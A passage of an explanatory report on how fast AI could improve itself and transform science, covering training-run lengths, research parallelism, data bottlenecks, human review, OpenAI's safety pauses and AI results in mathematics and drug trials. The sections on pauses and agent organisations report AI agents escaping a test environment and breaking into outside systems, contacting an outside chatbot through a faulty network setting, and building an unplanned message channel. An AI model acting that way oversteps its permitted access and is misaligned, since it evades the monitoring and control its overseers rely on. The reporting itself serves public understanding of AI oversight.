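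These figures assume that every round brings one doubling. If later rounds bring more, growth can stay faster than exponential even though the rounds stop shrinking. Four three-month rounds that multiplied ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256 would raise it about 33,000-fold in a year. When returns rise and rounds can't shrink to nothing, Ord considers the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

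Ord also finds it plausible that each round would bring roughly the same proportional gain. Progress would then speed up while AI shortened the rounds, grow exponentially at a fast rate once the rounds were as short as they could get, and level off near some limit. He doesn't find this reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

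*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a delay to the continuous growth model, so that better software can help with research only after a fixed time. It uses returns to research of about 1.4, which is enough for an explosion, and an initial doubling time of about four and a half months. Software efficiency then reaches infinity after about 17 months if there is no delay, but stays finite with a fixed delay of any length.

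Growth is still enormous with a delay of three months. The *number of doublings* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had doubled 20 times by one date would have doubled about 40 times some six months later, and about 80 times six months after that. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Their proof assumes that every improvement is subject to the delay, so it doesn't cover a company that can use some improvements immediately.

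### How much work researchers can do at the same time

The continuous growth model assumes that work can be divided without limit, so adding researchers always shortens a round. With a *λ* of 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and a billion times as many make progress about 250,000 times as fast.

The economist Philip Trammell finds this implausible. His *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. Someone has to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the production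 line at once, could shorten this, but someone has to develop the tools first.

Trammell therefore adds a limit to the model. At any moment, more researchers and chips increase useful research effort only until it reaches the amount of work that current methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He sees two reasons for this limit in AI research.

One limit is serial depth: a training run or an experiment contains long chains of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten a single experiment. Testing every possible model at once to avoid the wait is also impossible. Even if each number in a ten-trillion-number model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, too many to store, let alone test.

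The other is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AI copies share what they know so easily that Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies also think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks companies could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, however.

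What happens after the jump depends on how quickly the limit on useful parallel work rises.

| How fast the limit rises | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | The usual models hold, and the limit changes nothing |
| Faster than technology improves, but more slowly than research effort | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

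We can't tell these cases apart from past growth rates, because research teams were rarely large enough to reach the limit. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable after full automation. He objects to treating returns to research above one as sufficient evidence for an explosion, and especially to using them to predict its date. He also points out that the limit applies to adding researchers, and that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent.

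He proposes an experiment that companies could run now. They would give the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, to larger and larger teams of agents and measure how far each team got in a fixed time. Because every team would start from the same point, the results would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of problems getting harder. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far the limit moved.

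### How long a round takes in 2026

Chan and colleagues put frontier training runs at three months or more and consider them the most significant of the slow steps. Runs are no shorter than they were a few years ago. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 38 models that the length of frontier runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. An explosion requires the generation time to shrink, but this part of it was growing at least until then.

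A full round of improvement takes longer than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this run comes only after a long series of experiments.

Public figures for the other stages are much poorer. Neither Epoch AI nor Chan and colleagues give separate times for evaluation or for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A-Evolve-Training's four rounds of post-training took several weeks, which suggests that a round of that kind can take as little as a week or two. Evaluation may become slower as models improve, because testers who want to know whether a model can carry out a long project have to wait while it tries. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists the rising cost of checking results as one possible limit on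 long-term growth.

Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the first and longest part of training) and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures would be more informative than another estimate of the returns to research because they would show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

The shorter the rounds, the less each one must achieve. Ten years of software progress at threefold a year is a gain of about 59,000-fold. To fit that into six months, two three-month rounds would each have to improve efficiency 243-fold, which is five years' worth of progress. One-month rounds would each need about a sixfold gain, and one-week rounds about 1.5-fold. A company can keep doing research while its next model trains, but its AI researchers are still copies of the old model.

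### Ways to shorten the round

Companies have a reason to shorten their training runs if progress speeds up. A company that starts training earlier can train for longer, but with older methods and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing for the money each year, for a combined gain of about 4.05 times a year. The best length for a run is then 1 ÷ ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved at twice that pace, the same formula would give 4.8 months, and at ten times the pace about one month.

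Chan and colleagues calculate that, at current estimates of the returns to research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it down. At that pace, by the time a three-month training run finished, its methods would be as outdated as methods from two and a half years ago are today, so no company would want to wait that long.

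In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains how a company could shorten retraining. When better algorithms halve the compute needed for training, the company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. He estimates that, if retraining took no time, the pace of progress would double after software efficiency had doubled about five times. With retraining, it would take six doublings, because the company uses one to shorten the training run. Progress would still accelerate, but a little more slowly.

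That result assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually, well before AI takes over the research. Davidson also modelled AI taking over suddenly, when the first training run still takes as long as before. The table shows how many months pass in his model between full automation and infinite efficiency, with software efficiency already doubling every two to six weeks at the start.

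| Doublings needed for the pace to double | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

When retraining is included, only the most extreme row finishes within six months. Davidson calls the work a rough note, and it leaves out improvements that need no retraining, which could make the explosion faster. It also sets no minimum on the length of a training run, which is why the model can reach infinity. Adding a minimum would lengthen every figure that includes retraining, though the early months would change little.

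Faster chips would shorten the training run by making each step quicker, but new chips arrive too slowly to help much within the first half-year. A company can already shorten the run by training a smaller model, which needs less calculation at each step. The smaller model would be somewhat less capable, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

Improving a model without retraining it from scratch could save the most time. A company can put the same model through further post-training, or give it better tools and instructions. Some of these improvement cycles take only seconds. Ord doubts that they could sustain an intelligence explosion on their own, since each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an agent that kept redesigning its own tools would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same.

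Post-training is the strongest reason to think that rounds could be much shorter than three months, because it already supplies a growing share of the gains. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this approach can go. Ord's minimum would greatly slow progress in the first half-year if each generation still needed a new model trained from the beginning. But if most progress could come from post-training rounds of a week or two, six months would contain 13 to 26 of them, and the minimum would have little effect over that period.

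### Gathering data from the real world

Some of the data that AI needs doesn't exist yet, and recording it takes time. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues this in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AI research requires many skills that people learn by experience, such as designing experiments and running enormous computing clusters, and much of that knowledge has never been written down. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He suspects that companies would need months of recordings just to begin, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

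Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for training AI models. He told Transformer that his company depends on scarce human experts. For example, tasks that teach a model to resist hidden malicious instructions need people who are very good at attacking AI systems. He says companies that try to go faster "just produce slop".

Forethought replies that these estimates assume today's learning methods, which need far more examples than a person does. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. If automated researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people, AI could master a job from a modest amount of messy data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each. The method should also work for new kinds of work, even though a trained model often doesn't. For example, Google DeepMind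 used the same method to train AlphaZero to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

Human learners prove that such a method is possible, but not that AI could find one within months. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at inventing wholly new approaches. Even if they succeeded, the four months of recording would come after the explosion in AI research, leaving little time to solve anything with the result within the strong claim's "months".

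Forethought accepts that a shortage of data would slow the explosion itself. Today's models understand the Transformer design because people have written millions of pages about it, but nobody will have written about a technique that an AI invented last week. AI would have to produce its own teaching material, and once it passed human level, it could no longer copy human experts. Forethought would be surprised if this more than doubled the length of an explosion, and it expects progress to keep accelerating. In its example, two steps that would have taken four months and one month instead take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

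That holds if the shortage makes every step longer by the same percentage. If gathering data instead added a fixed two months to each step, the same two steps would take six months and three months, and no later step could take less than two. Recording people at work seems closer to the second case, because a day's work takes a day to record, whereas AI can produce artificial examples faster as it improves. So the delay depends largely on how much of the data has to come from outside the computer. Forethought expects an explosion in AI research to need little such data, but considers it plausible that missing data will significantly delay AI taking over that research.

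## How organisations slow the process, and whether they must

Much of the waiting in AI development is for people to read a change, approve it or decide that a model is safe, rather than for training runs or data. These steps don't have to take a fixed amount of time, so they can slow an intelligence explosion only while AI can't do them or people refuse to let it.

### Review when code costs almost nothing

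Anthropic warns that human review will limit AI development if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. A company in this position can let changes wait, read them less carefully or have AI read them too.

Anthropic tested its Claude reviewer on past bugs and found that it can catch ones that very good engineers had missed. But the test didn't measure how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss, which a company would need to know before removing its human reviewers.

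Claude needs less correction than it used to. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded. About one in four of these tasks still fails, and someone has to notice when that happens.

Faster coding has also shifted delays to other stages of the work. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so it has to choose among them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find security flaws in widely used software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. The slow part of cyber defence is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic suggests that spotting and clearing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill for an organisation.

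### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

Some delays are deliberate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and let the work resume one workload at a time.

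On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

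The second pause began on September 20. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, an agent in training had exploited a faulty network setting to question an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

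On September 28, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a more regular system with three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolation. Staff then use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Finally, the company releases it to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI already had a chain of approval for its safeguards, described in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership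 accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The review before staff use matters most for self-improvement, because a model has to pass it before it can work freely on the company's own code. If every model waited a month for approval, this part of the loop would take at least a month, however fast training became. Researchers could still use the model in isolation during that month, so the loop would slow down without stopping.

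In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be as thorough as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power.

The delays so far have been modest compared with the speedup in the strong claim. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, and the first stopped only part of the research. To fit ten years of progress into six months, a company would have to work at 20 times the old pace. If it lost 25 days, it would have to work at about 23 times the old pace for the rest of the time.

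Monitoring slows research even less. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that applied to all research compute and the company bought no extra chips, research would go about 8% slower under Greenblatt's formula.

Governments can also cause delays. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

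### How far AI has entered other work

Most firms outside the AI industry had barely started using AI in production by 2025. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, about 10% of firms said in August 2025 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4% two years earlier.

Surveys that count any use of AI give much higher figures but show little effect on output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

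In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) compared survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers with official records. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to chatbots. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the economists found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours.

These studies are already dated, because they mostly describe people using chatbots before agents could do a day's work unaided. Software shows how quickly use can grow once the tools are good enough. Programmers made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. But commits, like lines of code, measure activity, and a 14-fold rise could bring a far smaller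 rise in useful software.

### The lesson of the electric motor

Electricity is the usual example of a powerful technology that took decades to raise productivity. The economist Paul David describes this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, by which time electric motors supplied more than half of that power.

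In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

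A firm that gives its staff chatbots but keeps every form, meeting and approval is like the factory that only replaced its engine. Each employee may write a report in half the time, but getting it signed takes just as long. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that the process will take decades, largely because of this kind of delay.

The comparison supports the idea that gains come only after work is reorganised, but it is a poor guide to how long that will take. Factory owners had sound buildings and machines they didn't want to scrap, and engineers had to learn a new way of designing factories. A firm can change its software without replacing its buildings, and AI can help plan the change, though hospitals, power grids and building sites are more like the old factories.

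### Faster rebuilding and new firms

The best evidence that reorganising can go much faster comes from software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. He used Claude to rewrite about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, and he was the only engineer supervising the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

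The rewritten version of Bun was in everyday use within weeks. Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed", apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release in his own copy of Claude Code.

A larger project took longer, about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, so by that estimate the rewrite was roughly three to seven times faster.

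Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so nobody has to find out what customers want or persuade them to work differently. Sumner also had the authority to make the change. A bank replacing its accounting system would have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and keep every payment working on the day of the switch.

Outside decisions can interrupt even a project like Sumner's. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls that when the two met in San Francisco, the model Sumner had used was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls.

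New firms can avoid much of this reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue with just over 300 staff. That is more than $3 million per person, though the company pays for the AI models its customers use, so revenue overstates what the staff produce. Anthropic thinks that AI increasingly lets 100 people do what once took 1,000, and that those 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more if AI development becomes substantially automated.

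If such firms win customers from slower rivals, an industry can change even if its older firms never learn how. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did. But this kind of competition works best where customers can switch easily. A new firm cannot simply replace a court, a school system or the owner of the only power line into a city.

### Organisations made of AI agents

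A company staffed mostly by AI agents could still have organisational problems, although agents don't hold meetings or defend their departments. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent, even when developers have trained each agent to behave well.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave agents software and consulting tasks and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Psychologists have studied this tendency in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied organisational failure in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

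Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. The teams did better when one agent was in charge of safety, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification. So a company can't safely replace human reviewers just by adding agents to check one another.

The result suggests that such faults may not slow AI down for long, because appointing a safety lead is easy and an AI lead can work as fast as the rest of the team. But the experiments used set tasks, whereas OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a single lead might not keep up with a team that large. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents turned a shared software service into a message board, although the company had meant to keep them apart. An organisation of agents can therefore develop channels that its designers never planned, which gives people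 a reason to keep watching it.

### Delays that people choose to keep

Better AI can shorten many of these delays, but most of them also include a decision that people may want to keep for themselves.

| Delay | What better AI could take over | What people may choose to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reading every change and finding faults | Responsibility for what goes into use |
| Pause after an incident | Finding the cause and repairing the system | The decision that it is safe to resume |
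| Review before staff use or release | Running and interpreting the tests | The standard a model must meet |
| Government assessment | Measuring what a model can do | The power to restrict it |
| Reorganising a firm | Planning the change and rewriting the software | Agreement from staff, customers and owners |

OpenAI's September pause involved both work that could be done faster and a judgement about safety. The company took two and a half hours to stop the agent's work, and it has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. AI may also shorten the investigation and repairs, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. But OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and even with faster repairs it would still have had to decide how much confidence was enough.

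Competition can weaken such standards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to remain more protective than that rival. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

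Companies sometimes pause despite competition. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused training even though Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But both of OpenAI's pauses were short, and each followed a serious incident. Stopping for months because of something that might happen is much harder.

The companies would find this easier if they acted together. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause by OpenAI and rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Later that month, President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" and said the United States would keep its lead over China.

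Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. But verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the companies would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries took decades to build that kind of trust through earlier arms treaties.

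A pause also delays more work as research gets faster. At 20 times the old pace, the 11 days that OpenAI lost in September would have held back about seven months of ordinary progress, and a rival that kept working could have gained that much on OpenAI. But a company moving at that pace would also have 20 times as much new work to check for each day it continued.

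## Whether better AI would solve science and social problems in months

Step 4 of the strong claim concerns everything outside the AI companies. If AI far better than any scientist already existed, how soon it could solve a problem would depend on what still had to happen after it had the right idea.

| Problem | What still has to happen after the right idea | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| An open question in mathematics | Someone checks the proof | Hours to months |
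| A flaw in widely used software | Programmers repair it and users install the repair | Days to years |
| A disease without a good treatment | Patients take the drug in trials and regulators judge the results | About eight years |
| Pupils who have fallen behind | Teachers and pupils change what they do each day | Years |
| Too little electricity | Landowners and authorities agree, and crews build | Years, sometimes decades |

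AI's most impressive successes of 2026 belong in the top row, while most of what people call the main problems of science and society belongs in the lower rows.

### Mathematics, algorithms and codes

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a function called the zeta function all lie on one line, which would show how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

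Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people ran the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several other programs checked the steps. One of these programs checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By comparison, experts in the 1990s needed months to verify the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

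The proof was also found quickly. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. But Alpöge's timeline of the full proof, described in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), runs from an OpenAI result on October 6 to November 16. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him.

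Twelve days later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, rules that move every point of a space in a consistent way. In a space with finitely many complex dimensions, every operator maps some line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which physicists use in quantum mechanics. Claude built a counterexample, an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the single point zero and the whole space.

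Quick checking matters here because people had been wrong about this problem before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recalls that two mathematicians announced the opposite answer in 2013 and withdrew their paper after a gap was found within days. Claude's paper came with a Lean proof, but a proof checker can't establish that the formal statement matches the intended question. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) examined that separately and found that it does. Like the Riemann proof, Claude's proof built on an OpenAI result from October, so a discovery at one company can help its rival within weeks.

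Computer scientists made similar progress that month. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. On November 23, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, a method for finding one in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited their result before the month ended and also acknowledges help from AI. These are major results in theory, but the spanning tree algorithm has little practical benefit because older methods already came so close to linear time that few users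 would notice the difference.

In cryptography, solving a problem may mean finding a way to break a method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years when the model found the attack, using 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which was easy because nobody had deployed it yet. Replacing a method already in use takes far longer. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), the US standards agency NIST proposed giving users until 2035 to abandon the older methods that a quantum computer could break.

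AI has also finished in days or weeks work that experts expected to take years. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did it in 11 days, largely on its own, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the former physicist von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to do a huge calculation in a simplified theory that physicists study for its mathematics. Claude completed it within a month.

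A proof can also be correct long before anyone understands it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had not yet written an ordinary paper when he released it. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously, probably soon. The proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians who want to use its ideas elsewhere still have most of their work to do.

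### Discovery across whole fields

Famous results are a selective sample, because companies rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve. In August 2026, METR therefore looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares many public records, including these:

| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a program for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by June 24 |
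| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Security flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No visible change in pace |

METR concluded that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results had accelerated somewhat. It found no clear acceleration in seven records of how efficiently programs solve standard problems. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

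Counts like these are a poor measure of value. Across all software, the number of known flaws grew 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used grew only 10%. Attackers often use a flaw long after its discovery, so the second figure may still catch up. More papers don't necessarily mean more results per paper either. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper on arXiv, the site where researchers post their work.

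The lack of acceleration in efficiency is the most surprising finding, because programs are easy to test and AI is good at improving them. One of the seven records tracks how quickly people can train a small language model, which is close to what AI companies do. AI had made five contributions to it, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR suggests that people may have spent far more money on hunting for security flaws, or that companies keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy would explain why this record doesn't show the acceleration that METR later found inside Anthropic.

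The study is already out of date on mathematics. It listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as unsolved, but AI has since helped solve two, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, written entirely in Lean, in September, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### From a target to an approved drug

A proof checker can't establish that a drug works. A company usually begins with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and looks for a molecule that acts on it. It tests the molecule in cells and animals, then runs three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a large group. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimated how long each stage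 typically takes and how often a drug gets through it.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% |

If AI found the molecule instantly, nine years would remain. By Amdahl's law, drug development as a whole would be only 1.5 times as fast. If AI could also replace the animal tests, eight years would remain. These figures are old, but newer ones are no more encouraging. An industry report, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, puts the average time from Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years and the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 is approved at 7.9%.

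AI could help more by preventing failures. By the figures in the table, a drug that enters Phase 1 has a 12% chance of reaching patients. If companies tested drugs for a disease one at a time, they would need an average of eight or nine attempts to find one that works. Each attempt would last three and a half years on average, since most drugs fail early, so the whole process would take about 30 years. A drug that was certain to work would take eight years. In practice, companies test many drugs at once, so the saving would usually be smaller, but it could still be worth more than instant discovery.

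### AI-designed drugs in trials

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took about 18 months, a third of the usual time. The company had its molecule in early 2021, but the results of the first trial designed to look for a benefit came out more than four years later, in June 2025.

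*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) describes that trial, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is promising, but the groups were small and the disease progresses over years, so only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug keeps people alive.

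Zasocitinib, which Nimbus Therapeutics designed and sold to the drug company Takeda, has gone further. Nimbus used software from Schrödinger that combines physical simulation with machine learning. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the drug had worked in two Phase 3 trials against psoriasis, a skin disease, and that the company would apply for approval. Another drug already acted on the same protein, so this success is stronger evidence of AI's ability to design molecules than of its ability to find new causes of disease.

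Choosing what a drug should target seems to be harder than designing the molecule. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2, about the usual rate. Phase 1 mostly depends on the molecule, while Phase 2 also tests whether the company understood the disease. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, a drug entering Phase 1 would have a 19% chance of approval instead of 12%. That would be very valuable to patients, but it wouldn't shorten the trials of any drug that succeeds. Companies designed the drugs in this study years ago, with much weaker AI than they have now.

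### How much shorter trials could get

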